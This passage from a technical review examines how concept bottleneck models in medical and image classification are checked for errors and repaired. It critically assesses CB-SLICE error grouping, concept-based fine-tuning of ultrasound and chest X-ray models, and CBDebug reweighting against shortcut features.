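Past mistakes can also help to choose cases for review. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) store the internal representations of cases that a CBM got wrong and flag new cases that lie close to them. On ordinary bird photos, this separated mistakes from correct predictions about as well as the model's own confidence did, with AUCs of 0.85 for stored mistakes and 0.84 for confidence. In another version, each species had its own coloured patch in the training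 photos, but the test photos had no patches. The AUCs were then 0.85 and 0.77, although both methods could also use a few photos without patches. Stored mistakes seem most useful when the model has learned a shortcut, because it may then be confident and wrong.

In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise bad tumour outlines from patterns inside the network that drew them. They extracted the patterns with sparse autoencoders, as FaCT does. On prostate scans, the network had fewer and weaker active patterns when its outline was wrong. In one failed case, the patterns for two zones of the prostate were active but the one for "tumour" was barely active, which resembles a contradiction between concepts and output.

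Two radiologists agreed with every pattern name that Ma and colleagues showed them, but they saw only a sample, and those names had already passed an automatic comparison with annotated anatomy. People couldn't interpret some of the patterns that best predicted failure, so a radiologist may see that an outline has been flagged for checking without getting a reason she can assess. The system can also repair an outline by deleting suspicious regions, but it can't add a tumour that the network missed.

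### How CB-SLICE groups mistakes

A flag concerns one case, but a hospital that has collected several hundred of the model's mistakes may learn more by finding which ones have something in common. An *error slice* is a group of cases that share a property and on which the model fails unusually often. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for such groups in the concept scores of a CBM. The method needs a set of misclassified cases with true labels and true concepts.

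CB-SLICE begins by finding the concepts that most affect the model's predictions on these mistakes. For each concept i, it sets the score to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class probabilities ŷ move:

T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ with concept i absent ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ with concept i present ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ_i is the predicted probability of the concept, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The method averages T_i over the mistakes within each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

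This formula doesn't use the true concepts, so it measures influence, not error. In the invented melanoma, where the model missed the veil, T is 0.039 for the veil and 0.035 for the correctly detected network. If the model had missed the veil more confidently, with a score of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the veil's T would fall to about 0.009, because the formula gives little weight to a change to which the model assigns a low probability. The network's T would fall only to 0.031. Averaging over many mistakes may offset this, but a concept that the model nearly always misses with confidence could drop off the list.

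Next, CB-SLICE represents each mistake by the log-odds of the remaining concepts and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud is a group. Training also rewards groups from which a simple classifier can predict both the true concepts and the model's predicted concepts. Members of a good group therefore have similar images and similar errors, such as knees with real bone spurs that the model scored as absent. But only the concept scores determine a case's group, so a knee with missed spurs and a knee without spurs will end up together if all their scores are the same.

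The method identifies the concepts behind a group by changing each concept again and measuring how much the probability of belonging to the group changes. The five concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, and the display marks whether the model predicted each one correctly. The keywords describe the group, but correcting those concepts may not fix the labels. A reviewer can test this with the interventions used on the knee X-rays.

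There may be too many groups to examine, so CB-SLICE ranks them. A group ranks higher if it is compact and not too small, and if the model tends to give its cases the same wrong label.

### What CB-SLICE found and what it can miss

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weaknesses. They compared it with the earlier error-slice-finding methods Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2 and Spotlight, and with k-means, a standard clustering method. *Precision@10* is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the known weak group that best matches the discovered group. *Homogeneity* is the same share for the whole discovered group. The results below are for CBMs with sequential training.

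| Dataset | Known weak groups | Precision@10: CB-SLICE | Best other method | Homogeneity: CB-SLICE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1+1 not in red, 2+2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

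The advantage in homogeneity is large, but part of it probably comes from using only misclassified cases, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. Land birds on water make up about 4% of the images in the Waterbirds validation set but, as the published accuracies imply, about a quarter of the mistakes. A method restricted to mistakes therefore starts with a much higher proportion of the images it needs to group. Running the other methods on the mistakes alone would have been a fairer test of the grouping itself.

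The keywords can point to a less obvious repair. In one group of mistakes, the model had classified land birds on water as water birds. It had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for this group, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background may not fully explain these mistakes, because the model was right about roughly 80% of all land birds on water. Better training on size might therefore help more than new backgrounds.

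In other groups, all the keywords were correct but the label was still wrong. The model recognised both digits in the images of 1+1 without red but got every sum wrong, because only 25 of the 250 training examples of 1+1 lacked the colour. Konforti and colleagues recommend collecting more examples of such rare combinations. In medicine, a reviewer should first rule out a missing concept and a wrong reference label, since either would produce the same pattern. Counting how often the combination occurs in the training data would help her judge whether its rarity explains the errors.

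CB-SLICE can't identify a cause outside its concept list. In these experiments, the list always included the planted cause because the researchers added the backgrounds to the bird concepts and the colour red to the digit concepts. They acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concepts may weaken the method, but don't measure by how much. If dark corners caused a group of false melanoma diagnoses but weren't on the list, the method could split those cases across several groups or put them under a listed concept that often appears with dark corners. CCE similarly returned substitutes when "snow" was missing from its concept bank. None of the four datasets is medical or financial, and nobody tested whether the keywords help reviewers repair models.

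### Repairing ultrasound and chest X-ray models

In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) diagnose a model's errors and then repair the model. They fit a linear map from the internal representation of an ordinary image classifier to that of BioMedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. They then compute concept scores from the mapped representation, and a linear label predictor turns the scores into a medical diagnosis.

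Thapa and colleagues derived 34 concepts from clinical records for ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic, including ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and solid components, and consulted clinical experts on the final list. Experts also assessed the model's concept predictions and the suggested corrections on images unlike the training data. Thapa and colleagues describe the explanations as closely aligned with clinical reasoning, but don't report how many experts took part or how often they agreed. For chest X-rays, they extracted ten concepts from radiology reports by text matching and checked the model's predictions against those reports, without a new reading of the images.

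An algorithm, not the experts, produced the corrections used for the repair. For each wrong prediction, the algorithm is given the right label, finds the concept with the strongest effect on that label's score, and sets it to 0 and then to 1. If neither value produces the right label, it tries every combination of values for the two strongest concepts, then the three strongest, up to a limit. It keeps the first combination that works.

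In the invented melanoma, changing the network alone isn't enough, so the algorithm would set both the network and the veil to 1, which happens to match the image. But suppose the sharp border had a weight of −3, with the constant adjusted to keep the original score the same. The algorithm would then try the border first, set it to 0 even though the border really is sharp, and stop without detecting the veil.

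Fine-tuning then trains the label predictor on the altered concept scores with the correct labels. The rest of the model stays frozen, so if the concept predictor misses veils, it will continue to miss them. Another weakness is that the algorithm stops only when the label is right, so the label predictor already classifies every altered example correctly before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning can make it more confident about these examples, but there are no mistakes on them to correct.

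Thapa and colleagues expect this training to penalise reliance on misleading features, but that doesn't follow when the correction removes the feature. Suppose a scanner marking made the model classify a benign mass as malignant, and the algorithm set the marking's score to 0. A linear label predictor multiplies the marking's weight by that score, so training on this example doesn't change the weight. Training on the original scores with the label "benign" would change it.

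| Test images | Model without concepts | Concept model before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, similar to training data: accuracy / AUC | 89.0% / 0.920 | 85.0% / 0.916 | 85.0% / 0.917 |
| Ultrasound, different from training data: accuracy / AUC | 73.0% / 0.840 | 74.0% / 0.839 | 75.3% / 0.839 |
| Chest X-rays: accuracy / AUC | 53.7% / 0.82 | 57.0% / 0.82 | 59.0% / 0.84 |

Adding concepts lowered accuracy on the familiar ultrasound images by four points, and the repair recovered none of that loss. The 1.3-point gain on the unfamiliar images amounts to about eight images if this test used all 644 that the researchers had collected. The chest X-ray results improved more, but unevenly. The AUC for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) rose from 0.69 to 0.75, while the AUC for oedema fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

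These gains may not all carry over to new patients. Thapa and colleagues describe both the repair images and the test images as held out, but do not say whether the two sets overlap. If the sets overlapped, part of the improvement came from learning the test cases. The study also lacks a comparison with the same amount of fine-tuning on unaltered scores, which would show whether the concept changes mattered.

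### When a repair reaches new cases

A repair can fix the reviewed case but cause new mistakes if it changes the wrong part of the model. Raising the weight on the network concept from 2.5 to 3.4 would correct the invented melanoma, moving its score s from −0.5 to +0.31. But the score of a mole with the same concept scores, except for a veil score of 0, would rise from −0.7 to +0.11, and the model would call it malignant. The original error came from missing the melanoma's veil. A better veil detector would correct that error without changing the mole's diagnosis, and should also help with other melanomas whose veils the model misses.

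It also matters whether the mistakes have a common cause. Steinmann and colleagues stored simulated corrections and reused them automatically when a new case resembled an old mistake. They compared this with fine-tuning the model on the same data.

| Task | Accuracy before | With reused corrections | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, altered copies of the corrected photos | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
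| Odd or even digit, one digit rare in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digit, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird result is weak evidence about new birds, because the test photos were the corrected photos with added noise, blur or colour changes. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of stored corrections, as expected if each correction mainly helped with altered copies of its own photo. In the digit tasks, one systematic fault caused many mistakes, and using only a quarter of the corrections still improved accuracy on new images.

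All these corrections used true concept values. If a clinician made a wrong correction, it would spread to every similar case. The hospital could at least find it in the memory and delete it, which is much harder after fine-tuning.

When a model relies on a shortcut, deleting the concept behind it may not be enough. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, six people marked the background concepts that a bird classifier should not use. The main measure was accuracy in the group where the model did worst, such as water birds on land. For one type of concept bottleneck model, this accuracy fell from 26% to 14% after the researchers deleted the marked concepts, because the model had learned little else. Ordinary retraining raised it only to 33%, and the model replaced the deleted concepts with other background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo".

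The proposed remedy, CBDebug, changes how much each training case counts, so that the marked concept no longer predicts the label. Suppose a training set is half melanomas and half moles, and dark corners appear in 90% of the melanoma images and 10% of the mole images. Melanomas with dark corners make up 45% of the set and melanomas without them 5%. If corners and diagnosis were unrelated, each combination would make up 25%. CBDebug therefore gives a melanoma with dark corners a weight of about 0.56 (25/45) and one without them a weight of 5 (25/5). It also mixes images of the unwanted concept into some training images without changing their labels.

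With CBDebug, accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images rose to 52%, although results varied widely between sessions. On skin lesions, a language model marked the concepts instead of a person, and the AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, which is still close to guessing. On face photos, also with automated feedback, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 9% to 51%, while average accuracy fell from 76% to 69%.

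A developer who checks only the reviewed mistakes would miss a drop in accuracy on other cases. A better test uses mistakes with the same cause that were left out of the repair, and cases the model classified correctly before the repair.
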